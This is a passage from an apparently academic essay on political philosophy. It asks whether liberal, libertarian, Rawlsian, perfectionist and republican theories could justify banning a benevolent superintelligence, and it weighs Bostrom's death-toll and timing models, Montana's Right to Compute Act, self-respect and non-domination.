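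Wall is not convinced, because he thinks this kind of respect protects only the commitments that are central to a person's sense of who she is. Elena's love of free time may be peripheral. Her devotion to her children is surely central, but a ban on superintelligence does not denigrate mothers. A monk who believes that people should put contemplation above work would have a better complaint.

In *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* (2014), Wall credits Nussbaum with noticing that "reasonable" can mean only that a person treats others decently, or also that she thinks well. Nussbaum prefers the first meaning, which implies that the state must not denigrate astrology either. It seems odd to respect people because they can reason and then protect beliefs they have hardly reasoned about. Elena does not need such a generous standard, because she has thought about how she wants to live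 and can explain her view.

Parliament could make the law less insulting by leaving out the preamble and saying nothing about leisure. This would not satisfy Larmore or Quong, who object to the reasons for the law even when nobody states them.

### AI that promotes flourishing

Designers of AI systems already face the problem of paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, much as psychologists began to study well-being after decades of concentrating on illness. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warn that such a system could contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push users towards a narrow set of values, and present this as kindness.

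They would let users and communities decide what the system should aim at. They contrast "consented guidance", where people authorise the system to help them live up to their own goals, with "technocratic imposition", where somebody else defines or enforces the goals. Under consented guidance, a man who wanted to write a novel could tell the machine never to write a sentence of it for him, and Elena could tell it to do her tax return.

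By this standard the minister's ban is an imposition, and a machine with adjustable settings would be an alternative. But the settings would not make anyone need the man's novel. Laukkonen and colleagues also give communities a say, which brings back the original problem. If a nation can be a community, a majority that votes for a life without superintelligence might call its decision consented guidance, while Elena, who voted against it, would call it an imposition.

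Research on flourishing does not settle the matter in the minister's favour either. Laukkonen and colleagues borrow a conception of flourishing that includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. Elena hopes the machine will bring her more of several of these. To defend the ban, the minister would have to rank the other goods above the ones Elena hopes to gain.

### Forbidding only bad lives

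A supporter might answer that the ban does not impose an ideal, because it prevents only one bad way of living, in which people depend on a machine for everything. Von Platz (2012) takes a similar position in *Negative Perfectionism*. He admits that the tendency towards paternalism is the most serious problem for perfectionists who want the state to promote particular good lives, but he thinks it is less serious if the state only avoids promoting objectively bad ones. He compares having to choose either two or three, which leaves very little freedom, with being allowed to choose any number except those two, which leaves infinitely many options.

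Von Platz's theory suits the ban in one respect, because he wants to judge a society's basic institutions by the kinds of personality they produce, not to punish individual acts. A ban on superintelligence would likewise be a decision about what sort of society people grow up in. But its supporter would have to show that a society with a superintelligence would make many people's characters objectively bad. There would be a strong argument for the ban if superintelligence made people servile or unable to care about one another, but Elena would just be rested and home in the evenings, which doesn't make her character bad. Von Platz also acknowledges that majorities have often used the law against conduct that merely offended them, such as homosexual acts.

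### Whether people disagree any less about justice

The liberal argument so far relies on disagreement about the good life, but people also disagree about justice. Suppose Elena's neighbour Viktor believes that taxing his wages to pay for her children's school is theft. The state taxes him anyway. If it may act on a disputed view of justice, why not on a disputed view of the good? Philosophers call this the *asymmetry objection*.

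Michael Sandel's review of *Political Liberalism* raises a related difficulty about slavery. Before the American Civil War, Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the federal government to take no side on whether slavery was wrong and to leave the question to each territory. Sandel asks how Rawls can oppose slavery without relying on a comprehensive moral view, which Rawls wants to keep out of politics. Rawls can say that slavery contradicts the freedom and equality of citizens. But in 1858 a great many Americans denied that black people were or could be equal citizens, so that premise was disputed then, as the value of striving is today.

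Quong answers by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. In a *justificatory* disagreement, people share some basic premises and argue about what follows from them. In a *foundational* disagreement, they share no such premises. He argues that reasonable citizens' disagreements about justice are always justificatory, because they all accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. Their disagreements about the good are often foundational. If Viktor accepts those ideas, he can recognise Elena's argument about fair schooling as a real argument, even if he thinks it fails. But if someone argues that mathematical proof is the highest human activity, Elena may be unable to recognise that as a real argument.

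One problem is that people who disagree about the good often have plenty in common. Elena may agree that finishing something difficult is worthwhile, but deny that it is worth giving up her father's chance of a cure. Her disagreement with the minister would then resemble a disagreement about tax. But Quong doesn't need every disagreement about the good to be foundational. If all reasonable citizens must be able to accept the reasons for a ban, he only needs some of them to see no value in striving at all.

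A more serious problem is that Quong rules out some deep disagreement about justice by definition. If Viktor denies that fair cooperation gives anyone a claim on his wages, Quong may not count him as reasonable. Tahzib secures agreement about excellence in the same way, by imagining citizens who already value it. Quong needs to explain why his definition is any better than Tahzib's.

Quong can answer that a society must have rules about property and taxes, and that somebody will lose under any rules it adopts. Citizens therefore need some shared terms to settle such questions. They have no similar need to settle whether a proof is better than a family dinner. A superintelligence makes this less clear, because the state must either permit it or ban it. But an official could permit it because it would cure people, without claiming that leisure is better than striving, and most mathematicians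 would accept that reason. Quong's answer leaves a gap in the general theory, but it works well against a ban meant to protect the good life.

Butcher, in a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that thinking about justice requires beliefs about the good anyway. Ranking liberties by importance is hard without some idea of what people need them for. Freedom of religion matters more than freedom to drive on either side of the road because religion matters more in people's lives. Rawls tries to meet this need with a short list of *primary goods*, such as liberties and income, which people want whatever else they want. The minister could appeal to those goods too, but they don't include striving.

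### Why a true claim should be off limits

If some activities are better than others, as Rawls grants, why should a state ignore this knowledge? Richard Arneson, in "Liberal Neutrality on the Good: An Autopsy" (2003), sees no reason to bar a well-supported claim from politics merely because it is about the good life. The state acts on facts about medicines even when some citizens deny those facts. If a life of striving is better for Elena, keeping that truth out of politics only leaves her worse off. Tahzib similarly asks why public reason should let imaginary citizens block rules that are correct. He answers that laws everyone can accept make a kind of friendship possible between citizens.

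Liberals can reply that being right does not always give someone the authority to act. A surgeon who knows that an operation would help a patient has a reason to explain this, and perhaps to plead, but still needs the patient's consent to operate.

Arneson's question also raises a difficulty for liberals, who need a standard for who counts as reasonable that is neither too strict nor too loose. If a reasonable view must survive new information and serious criticism, then no one could reasonably oppose a truth about the good that the evidence clearly supported. But if any sincere search for meaning counts as reasonable, reasonable people will reject almost every law, including laws about justice.

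But the claim behind the ban does badly even by a high standard. It holds that achievement outweighs the health and leisure a superintelligence would bring. Many careful people believe that achievement is good, but this claim goes further, and even Hurka, who defends the value of achievement, thinks a utopia of games might be better on balance. Arneson's argument would help a government acting on a much better established claim, such as that friendship is better than a life alone with a drug habit.

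### Whether a ban falls within public reason

Rawls applies these restrictions only to *constitutional essentials*, meaning the structure of government and citizens' basic rights, and *matters of basic justice*, such as the distribution of income and wealth. On other questions, such as preserving wilderness and funding museums, he says citizens and legislators may "vote their more comprehensive views" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is more permissive than his first book, in which he said the state may not tax people for the sake of opera's intrinsic value without their consent.

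A supporter could compare a ban on superintelligence with a law protecting wilderness. Voters may keep a valley free of roads because they think a wild valley is finer, even though a road would save other people time. In the same way, they might keep human effort free of superintelligence. Using a particular technology is not one of Rawls's basic liberties, and neither is owning a factory, so on this reading Elena has lost an ordinary vote.

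But forbidding superintelligence looks like a matter of basic justice, because a benevolent one might transform the distribution of income, end most paid work and cure diseases that now kill millions. A road through a valley, by contrast, does not change who governs the country or how people earn a living. Supporters want the ban because they expect superintelligence to empty people's work of its value and end their self-rule. If they are right, it is hard to treat the ban like a decision about museums.

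Other philosophers doubt that Rawls can draw this line. Kent Greenawalt objects that nearly everything a government does has some effect on rights or resources. Quong sees no good reason to stop at essentials and would require public reasons whenever citizens exercise political power over one another. Larmore's argument would cover any coercive law, including one that sends developers to prison. Quong and Larmore would therefore give Elena's objection at least as much weight as Rawls does. On the most natural reading of Rawls, the requirement of public reason already applies to the ban.

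This does not stop anyone from praising effort. Rawls's rules do not apply to churches, universities or ordinary conversation, so a pope can defend the dignity of work in an encyclical without giving reasons that atheists share. Even in political debate, Rawls lets people offer religious reasons if they also give public ones in due course. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* describes a *duty of civility*, under which legislators and other officials should explain their positions on fundamental questions in terms of political values that other citizens could share. The duty is moral, not legal, so nobody could punish a legislator who voted for the ban because he believed that idleness corrupts people, but he would still owe Elena a reason based on values she could share.

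## The libertarian objection and the cost of forgone benefits

Suppose Elena, the warehouse worker, and nearly all her neighbours come to agree with the minister that a life of effort is better than the easy life she wanted. The liberal objection to the ban would then be much weaker, because the minister could give them a reason they accept. Libertarians would object as strongly as before. They think the ban wrongs the engineer who wants to build a superintelligence and the customers who want to use it, even if a life of effort really is better and most people believe it is.

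### Rights that limit even good causes

Robert Nozick makes the classic libertarian argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thinks of rights as *side constraints*, or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. For example, if a mob enraged by a crime will kill several people unless the police punish somebody for it, an official who wanted to minimize violations of rights might frame an innocent man. If she respected side constraints, she would refuse, because the man's rights limit what she may do to him even to save others.

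Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now for her own later benefit, but when a state sacrifices one citizen for others, that citizen does not get the benefit. He concludes that a state may protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but may not prohibit their activities "for their own good or protection". A good-life ban would therefore violate the engineer's right to use his own labour and equipment, even if it improved millions of lives.

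Nozick thought that more than pleasure matters, and he invented the experience machine partly to show that people want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. But under his theory of rights, a state may not stop an adult from plugging into the machine, so he could share much of the minister's ideal and still reject the ban.

Nozick does let people prohibit activities that put others at risk, provided they compensate those they disadvantage. A community may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, if it compensates him. A safety ban might qualify, but a ban on a benevolent superintelligence would not. He also leaves open whether a state may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A supporter of the ban could say that the end of human striving would be such a horror, though a world of healthy, rich and mostly contented people hardly seems horrific.

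### Perfectionists who reject perfectionist politics

Douglas Rasmussen and Douglas Den Uyl reach similar political conclusions from an ethical theory much closer to the minister's. In *Norms of Liberty* (2005), they agree with Aristotle that some lives are objectively better than others, but add that flourishing takes a different form for each person. Knowledge, friendship and health belong in every good life, but a mother with a sick father may be right to weigh them differently from an unmarried mathematician. People also have to achieve flourishing through their own choices, so nobody else can provide it for them.

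Rasmussen and Den Uyl distinguish the norms that guide a person towards a good life from *metanorms*, which let people who flourish in different ways live together. They regard individual rights as metanorms. Every form of flourishing requires self-direction, and rights protect it by forbidding people to use one another's bodies and property without consent. They think the law should do only this, leaving families, friends and churches to help people live well. Unlike Raz, they would not let the state tax people to create good options, so they reject subsidies for unaided mathematics as well as the ban.

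A supporter of the ban could answer that self-direction needs more than freedom from force. If people who lived with a superintelligence slowly stopped judging for themselves, a state that cared about self-direction would have a reason to act. Rasmussen and Den Uyl can reply that someone who consults a machine is still acting on her own judgment, while an engineer in prison is not. This reply is convincing only if self-direction requires as little as they suppose. Wall would not accept it, because he thinks an autonomous person must go on making her own decisions.

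### One reasonable objector

Gerald Gaus shares Rawls's concern with justifying laws to people who disagree, but his conclusions are much closer to those of the libertarians. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) he defends a presumption in favour of liberty, under which people do not have to justify how they use their freedom to others unless they interfere with somebody else's agency. *Liberty, Presumption of*, an entry in a libertarian encyclopedia, similarly places the burden of proof on whoever challenges an act, usually the government. Under this presumption, an engineer who wants to build a superintelligence does not have to prove that there is no good reason against it.

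Gaus sets a high standard for meeting that burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives the general principle that a coercive law is justified in a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. Gaus allows those reasons to differ, as they do when one person trades apples for another's bananas. This helps supporters of the ban in one way, because a nun could endorse it for the sake of humility, a trade unionist for dignity and a mathematician for proof, without needing a reason they all share.

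But every other citizen needs a sufficient reason too. If Elena had kept her original views, she would have had none, and her objection could have defeated the law. The philosopher Boettcher, a critic of this approach, points out that one qualified citizen's reason for a law may be too weak to justify it, while a single citizen's reason against it may be enough to block it.

For Gaus, a reason counts only if it would survive sustained criticism and new information, so Elena could not block the ban merely by disliking it. Her wish to see her father cured would probably meet that standard. Parliament could not overcome her objection by putting the ban in the same bill as popular spending on hospitals, because Gaus wants each law justified separately unless it interacts strongly with others. A smoking ban and a corn subsidy, for example, need separate justifications.

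Gaus could accept a ban that every citizen had sufficient reason to endorse, but Nozick would also want the engineer's actual consent. The difference hardly matters in practice, because in a country of millions somebody will have a good reason to want a superintelligence, so a ban is unlikely to meet even Gaus's condition.

A test this strict might rule out almost every law. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the politics that Gaus considers justified as quite narrow and close to classical liberalism. Gaus can reply that nearly everyone has reason to prefer some law on assault or property to none, even if it is not the law they would have chosen. The ban is different, because people who want a superintelligence would rather have no law on the subject.

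The presumption of liberty can also be disputed. Gaus relies on a thought experiment by Stanley Benn, in which a man sits on a beach splitting pebbles. He doesn't owe a stranger a justification for this, but if she handcuffs him, she owes him one. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* objects that such a case shows at most something trivial, because it treats one moral concern as the only relevant one. Splitting pebbles affects nobody else, but if it were about to start a landslide, the man might have to justify it first.

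### The right to compute

Some American legislators have tried to write a similar presumption into law. Governor Greg Gianforte of Montana signed the first such statute on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes. If such a restriction infringes the rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". "Computational resources" includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

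Under the Act, a compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. They do not include striving or self-rule, but the list is not exhaustive. The original bill, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), limited compelling interests to those "in public health or safety", which would almost automatically have ruled out a ban meant to protect the good life. Legislators removed those words, so a lawyer defending a ban could at least argue that human dignity is an interest of the highest order.

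She would have more trouble showing that the ban was necessary and narrowly tailored, since the state could subsidise difficult work or restrict particular uses of the machine instead. She might also argue that once a ban is in force, building a superintelligence is no longer a lawful purpose. A court would probably resist this, because the same argument would exempt any restriction from the Act.

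The Act offers limited protection against a ban. It applies only to state and local government and expressly does not preempt federal law, so it would not stop Congress from passing Sanders and Casar's bill. Montana's legislators could also repeal it, although they claim that the state constitution protects the right to compute.

Other states have considered similar laws. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* names New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and reports that a bill in Idaho failed in committee. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, supported the New Hampshire bill because it "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* records that the New Hampshire bill went to interim study and did not become law.

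The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expresses the political mood behind such laws in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that allowing such deaths is "a form of murder". The charge is exaggerated, since a legislator who blocks a cure does not intend anyone's death. Andreessen also insists that people are meant to be useful, productive and proud, and fears that a universal basic income would turn them into "zoo animals". He shares much of the minister's ideal but wants to remove legal obstacles to AI rather than add one.

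### The cost in lives

Andreessen's point about deaths does not depend on libertarian rights. Someone who cares nothing for property could oppose the ban because people would die as a result, whereas Nozick would oppose it even if it saved lives. The point about deaths challenges the third premise of the case for a ban, that the loss of achievement and self-rule outweighs the benefits a superintelligence would bring.

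About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses this daily figure for a world without superintelligence. The World Health Organization attributes at least 43 million deaths in 2021 to noncommunicable diseases, including about 19 million to heart disease and strokes and 10 million to cancer. Nobody knows how many deaths a superintelligence could prevent, or how soon, but if it could prevent even a tenth of them, a ban would lead to about six million more deaths a year.

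Bostrom's working paper asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, considering only their own interests. He leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. His simplest model compares building it now with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, their risk of dying each year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Immediate launch is better for existing people if

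*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *x* is the probability that the machine kills everyone, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of dying without it and with it, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life without it and with it. If quality stays the same, the limit on *x* is about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

If the superintelligence is benevolent, the risk is zero, and Bostrom's formula can test the good-life ban, though he does not apply it this way himself. Suppose the loss of achievement and self-rule makes every year of life worse. If people would live 1,400 years, that loss would have to reduce each year's value by more than 97% before the ban was better for people alive today. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, a reduction of a third is enough. If people would live 1,400 years but discount the future by 3%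 a year, the threshold is about 44% in Bostrom's discounted version of the model. A perfectionist who thinks life without achievement is half as good should therefore oppose the ban on the first set of assumptions and support it on the other two.

This makes the benefits forgone under a ban less decisive than the death toll suggests. Much depends on whether extra centuries of life are worth having. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which people who have lived to about seventy gain little from living longer. A supporter of the ban might find this view attractive, since seventy years is long enough to achieve a great deal. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth extending because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of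 a remaining year for excellent health.

Critics have mostly attacked the paper for its attitude to danger. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the paper's case for rushing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances, and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. That objection does not apply to a benevolent superintelligence.

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while researchers make superintelligence safer. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, it is a little over nine years. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which in a world of about eight billion people would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay, and more realistic death rates would make the best delays longer.

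He does not recommend a policy based on these models alone, but he warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, and those in charge might always be too young and healthy to feel any urgency. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so they would lose the most from a ban.

### Whether building a superintelligence is a private act

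The engineer's freedom resembles the pebble-splitter's only if what he builds concerns him alone. But a superintelligence would also affect people who never used it, so a supporter of the ban can say that libertarians treat a decision that affects everyone like a private sale.

Nozick discusses a small-scale version of this complaint. Twenty-six men and twenty-six women want to marry, and the members of each sex all rank the other sex in the same order. The most popular man and woman marry, then the next two, and so on, until the last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Other people's choices have narrowed their options, but nobody has violated their rights, so Nozick considers their choice voluntary. He could say the same of mathematicians whose theorems nobody needs any more. But a superintelligence might narrow nearly everyone's options at once. Anyone who thinks this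 needs more justification than the other couples' marriages do has a reason to doubt that rights are all that matters.

Gaus's theory supports the complaint better. He says people need a justification for thwarting another's agency, and this applies to builders as well as governments. A carpenter who has spent thirty years learning to make tables that people depend on could claim that the engineer is thwarting him. The engineer would then owe him a justification, and the carpenter's objection might be as good as Elena's. But Gaus makes liberty the default when people cannot justify a law to everyone. Without a law, the engineer goes ahead, so the carpenter loses by default before anyone has compared their claims.

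Gaus could answer that the engineer is not interfering, because the carpenter can go on making tables, just as he could if a furniture factory opened nearby. But the engineer relies on coercion too. If the carpenter joined a crowd blocking the entrance to a data centre, the police would remove him. Everyone has reason to accept property laws in general, but the carpenter could still ask why they should protect this use of property. An answer would have to compare what he and Elena's father each stand to lose, and the presumption of liberty does not provide that comparison.

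### Patients who refuse the operation

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences. People may want things that a count of healthy years does not measure, such as living in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that his analysis can inform it. He adds that a superintelligence could explain the world better and most people already live among devices they do not understand.

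But humanity cannot give or refuse consent as a single patient can. A surgeon needs the patient's consent however great the benefit, and likewise the prospect of preventing millions of deaths does not by itself entitle anyone to impose a superintelligence on people who do not want one. They could refuse its medicine, but they could not avoid its effect on the value of their work unless they could form a community beyond its reach, as Nozick hoped people with different ideals would do.

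The same principle counts against the ban, because patients who want the cure have not consented to go without it. Either policy imposes a loss on people who reject it, so the size of each loss matters after all, and a dying patient stands to lose more than the carpenter does.

A government could reduce the patient's loss by banning superintelligence but allowing narrower AI for medical research. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would make a much longer wait reasonable. He suggests that waiting fifty years to launch superintelligence might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. But he doubts that less advanced AI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Many people who are ill today would die before those treatments reached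 them.

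## Reasons for a ban that do not rest on an ideal of life

The minister could stop trying to convince Elena that a life of effort is better and look for a reason she already has to accept a ban on superintelligence. Liberals would let him try, because they object to laws that depend on a contested ideal of life, and he may be able to justify the ban without one.

Citizens with different conceptions of the good must be able to accept his new reason as a reason, even if some think other reasons outweigh it. It must also still apply if the superintelligence is benevolent, because a reason that no longer applies once the machine is safe supports only a ban on safety grounds.

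### Security and political equality

Physical security meets the first condition, since Elena and the minister both want their children to live. But it fails the second, because a benevolent superintelligence is assumed to be safe. If the minister answered that nobody could ever know a superintelligence was safe, he would be making Stop AI's argument.

Political equality is harder to set aside. Besides an equal vote, Rawlsian liberals want the *fair value of the political liberties*, which means that citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, however rich they are. Elena has good reason to want this, because otherwise richer people will write the laws she lives under. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes a similar demand. It opposes AI monopolies that concentrate power and calls for democratic support for decisions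 about AI's role in work and civic life, "not unilateral corporate or government decree".

A machine could make everyone healthier and richer while making its owner far more influential than anyone else. If every legislator relied on one company's system for advice, that company's directors would have influence that no voter could match. Political equality is therefore a reason to control who owns the machine and who may use it, even if the machine benefits everyone. A public body could run it, for example, and give every party and citizen the same access. Political equality would require a ban only if no such arrangement could work.

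Equality is also comparative, so a superintelligence that made everybody's political opinions equally unimportant would not violate it. Someone who regrets that loss of influence wants citizens to have substantial power as well as equal power. That is a concern for collective self-rule, which Elena may care about much less than the minister does.

### Rawls on self-respect

An appeal to self-respect may be more useful to the minister, because people left with nothing difficult or necessary to do might come to think less of themselves.

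Rawls thinks self-respect is perhaps the most important primary good. In section 67 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says that a person who respects herself is convinced that her plan of life is worth carrying out and confident that she can carry it out, so far as that is in her power. Without self-respect, he writes, "nothing may seem worth doing". A nun needs it as much as a chemist does, so a government can support it without ranking their ways of life. A government cannot give people self-respect directly, but it can provide the *social bases* of self-respect, such as equal rights, which make it easier for people to value themselves.

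Rawls thinks two things normally support people's conviction that their plan of life is worthwhile. They need others they respect to appreciate what they do. Belonging to one group that shares their interests is enough, even if its standards are modest, as in a village choir. They also need a plan that satisfies what he calls the *Aristotelian Principle*.

Rawls sets out this principle in section 65. Other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and they enjoy it more as those abilities become more developed or more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess. He suggests that complex activities satisfy a desire for variety and leave room for ingenuity. Watching other people do something well also makes us want to learn to do it. A plan that contains nothing complex is likely to seem dull and to give the person who follows it little sense of competence.

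The principle describes what people tend to enjoy. Rawls does not claim, as Bradford and Hurka do, that difficult activities are better. He imagines an intelligent man who enjoys only counting blades of grass in parks, and accepts that counting grass is what is good for this man.

The minister could build an argument on this account. Rawls observes that people who seek knowledge or make beautiful things usually help others with their plans too, which is partly why others praise them. If a superintelligence provided better knowledge and more beautiful things, the praise might stop, and people might then conclude that their plans were not worth carrying out. An essay in *Having Too Much*, a collection on whether the state should limit personal wealth, argues similarly that self-respect is more important than wealth above a certain threshold, so the state may restrict very large fortunes if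 it must to protect the social basis of everyone's self-respect. A ban on superintelligence would likewise give up wealth for the sake of self-respect.

But a limit on fortunes takes money only from people who already have more than enough, while a ban would also deny cures to the sick. The Aristotelian Principle doesn't favour a ban either. Chess is as complex as it was before computers beat people at it, and people still enjoy it. Elena's night shifts give her little chance to use her abilities. If a machine packed the orders, she would have time to learn algebra or join the choir. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls also wants the state to guarantee everyone enough income and wealth to maintain their self-respect as free and equal persons. A benevolent superintelligence would make that guarantee much easier to afford.

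The argument is stronger when it concerns appreciation, since people might find it harder to admire work that nobody needs. Whether they would is an empirical question, and no society has yet lived with a superintelligence. Philosophers also lack a reliable way to identify threats to self-respect. Schemmel, in *On Egalitarian Pluralism and the Fragility of Self-Respect*, accepts that no general criterion separates the social relations that objectionably threaten it from those that do not.

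The minister cannot use Rawls's theory of the good to protect individual self-rule. Rawls writes that the theory does not "attribute any special value to the process of deciding", and he leaves each person to judge how much deliberation is worth the trouble. A woman who was happy to let a machine choose her pension, diet and holidays could have a rational plan of life.

### Kramer on pride in other people's achievements

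Matthew Kramer, who compared governments that try to improve their citizens to a village busybody, thinks Rawls should have focused on *warranted* self-respect. This is the level of self-esteem that suits a person's successes, failures, abilities and relationships, and people can judge that level too high or too low. In *On Political Morality and the Conditions for Warranted Self-Respect* (2017), he argues that a government's "foremost responsibility" is to create conditions in which every member of society can be warranted in feeling solid self-respect.

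Kramer thinks the government should first secure basic rights and liberties, but should also promote outstanding achievements in art, science and sport, because people can justifiably take pride in what other members of their society do. Many Finns are proud of Sibelius, and they need not think they deserve credit for his music. Kramer argues that a person's life includes her connections to other people, and that it goes better when those people do well. Conversely, a citizen of a country that has achieved nothing has some reason to think her own life has gone less well.

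Kramer calls this view *aspirational perfectionism*. An *edificatory* perfectionist subsidises opera tickets to improve the audience. Kramer's *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect*, adapted from his book *Liberalism with Excellence*, defends the same subsidy because composers need audiences to write great operas. He welcomes any improvement in listeners' taste as a by-product.

The minister could extend this reasoning to superintelligence, though Kramer does not. If machines made all the great discoveries, living scientists and composers would give their fellow citizens much less to be proud of. A ban would preserve that source of pride for Elena without requiring her to strive or implying that she lives badly.

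However, much of what Kramer says counts against the extension. He thinks people can be proud of their predecessors, and a superintelligence would not undo past achievements such as Shakespeare's plays. He also thinks people can be proud of cathedrals and mountains, so they could presumably be proud of a superintelligence that their own society had built. And he denies that being outdone gives anyone a good reason to feel worthless. In his view, people who despair at somebody else's brilliance make the mistake of judging themselves by the fact that they are not that person. A mathematician who despaired because a machine was better at proofs would be making a similar mistake.

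Kramer also limits what a government may do to create opportunities for pride. He accepts that people who overcome poverty or disability can be especially proud, but says a government must never impose such hardships so that people can overcome them. A ban would not make anyone ill, but it would stop people from using superintelligence to cure the sick so that citizens could stay proud of their human doctors. That is uncomfortably close to what Kramer forbids.

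Philosophers disagree about whether Kramer's reason is neutral. According to the publisher's summary of *Liberalism with Excellence*, Kramer rejects the requirement of neutrality. Reiff (2022), in *Neutrality and Excellence*, thinks Kramer concedes too much. Reiff argues that a state can promote warranted self-respect without favouring one conception of the good, because everyone needs it, and he would have preferred to call the theory "aspirational liberalism". His argument is plausible for the goal, but officials who pursued it would have to decide which achievements make a society excellent, and Elena might see nothing excellent in a proof. Kramer's own description of his theory therefore seems more accurate.

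The theory also has critics who agree that the state should support self-respect. In *The Self-Respect of Democratic People*, Van Wietmarschen (2018) objects that Kramer attends only to whether self-respect is warranted, which obscures stigma, marginalisation and discrimination. A cleaner whose neighbours despise her job may have every reason to respect herself and still find it very hard. He also thinks vicarious pride is the wrong explanation of how other people's excellence supports a citizen's self-respect. He proposes that citizens of a democracy draw self-respect from creating and maintaining just political institutions together.

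This alternative might suit the minister better than Kramer's theory. People who let a machine write their laws would no longer be maintaining their institutions themselves, even if the laws were excellent. But parliament could prevent that by reserving lawmaking for humans while still letting the machine design medicines.

### Whether non-domination is neutral

A republican could argue for a ban on the ground that people are unfree under any power they cannot check, as the slave in Pettit's example is unfree under a kindly master. Pettit thinks this ideal suits a society in which people disagree about the good. In *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, Lovett and Whitfield (2013) examine whether he and other republicans can justify this claim.

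Lovett and Whitfield distinguish three strengths of perfectionism. A strong perfectionist thinks one conception of the good is correct and wants the state to discourage all others. A moderate perfectionist wants the state to encourage the best conception, discourage bad ones, and leave alone those that are acceptable but less good. A weak perfectionist wants the state only to discourage bad conceptions. Republicans must be at least weak perfectionists, because they want to discourage any way of life that involves dominating other people. Lovett and Whitfield think this is compatible with a moderate form of neutrality, just as a state can oppose fascist ways of life and still be neutral among the rest.

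Republicans can also reject strong perfectionism. A state that suppressed every way of life except one would need intrusive and arbitrary powers, and people who did not fit in might become outcasts whom employers and neighbours could easily dominate. But these arguments do not exclude moderate perfectionism. Republicans also cannot exclude it by arguing, as Rawls does, that reasonable people will always disagree about the good. Their usual objection to domination is that nobody can flourish under it, which is itself a claim about the good, although a thin one. Lovett and Whitfield conclude that republicans must either accept that some moderate perfectionism may be compatible with their theory or give up their main argument for non-domination.

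Non-domination is therefore slightly perfectionist, but far less so than the ideal of striving. Some traditional Christians, who recommend patience under domination, might reject the premise. Elena would almost certainly accept it, because she knows what it is like to depend on a supervisor's mood.

She would have more reason to object if the minister said that free citizens must also be politically active. In *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, Moen (2023) argues that the institutions Pettit recommends also reduce ordinary interference, so they are less distinctively republican than he believes. In Moen's view, Pettit could make them distinctive only by requiring citizens to lead politically engaged lives, and then the institutions would no longer be neutral. A ban can stay neutral in this respect if it is meant to prevent one company from ruling everyone, but not if it is meant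 to keep people interested in politics.

If the machine is benevolent, the danger of domination comes from whoever controls it. People might gain a great deal by flattering the executives who could change its instructions, though they would gain nothing by flattering a machine that treated everyone alike. *Rawls and Non-Domination* treats this kind of servility as the sign of domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) compares domination with the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea of subordination and quotes Kolodny's phrase "having no other individual as master". The executives are individuals, but it is debatable whether the machine would be one. As with political equality, the obvious remedy is to share control, so non-domination supports a ban only if citizens could not share it effectively.

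### Keeping options open for later generations

Superintelligence would also affect people who are not yet born and cannot vote on it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says that AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Rawls gives similar advice to an individual planning her life. His *principle of postponement* is that, other things equal, she should avoid committing herself until she has a clear view of the relevant facts. He adds that she should not care less about a part of her life merely because it comes later.

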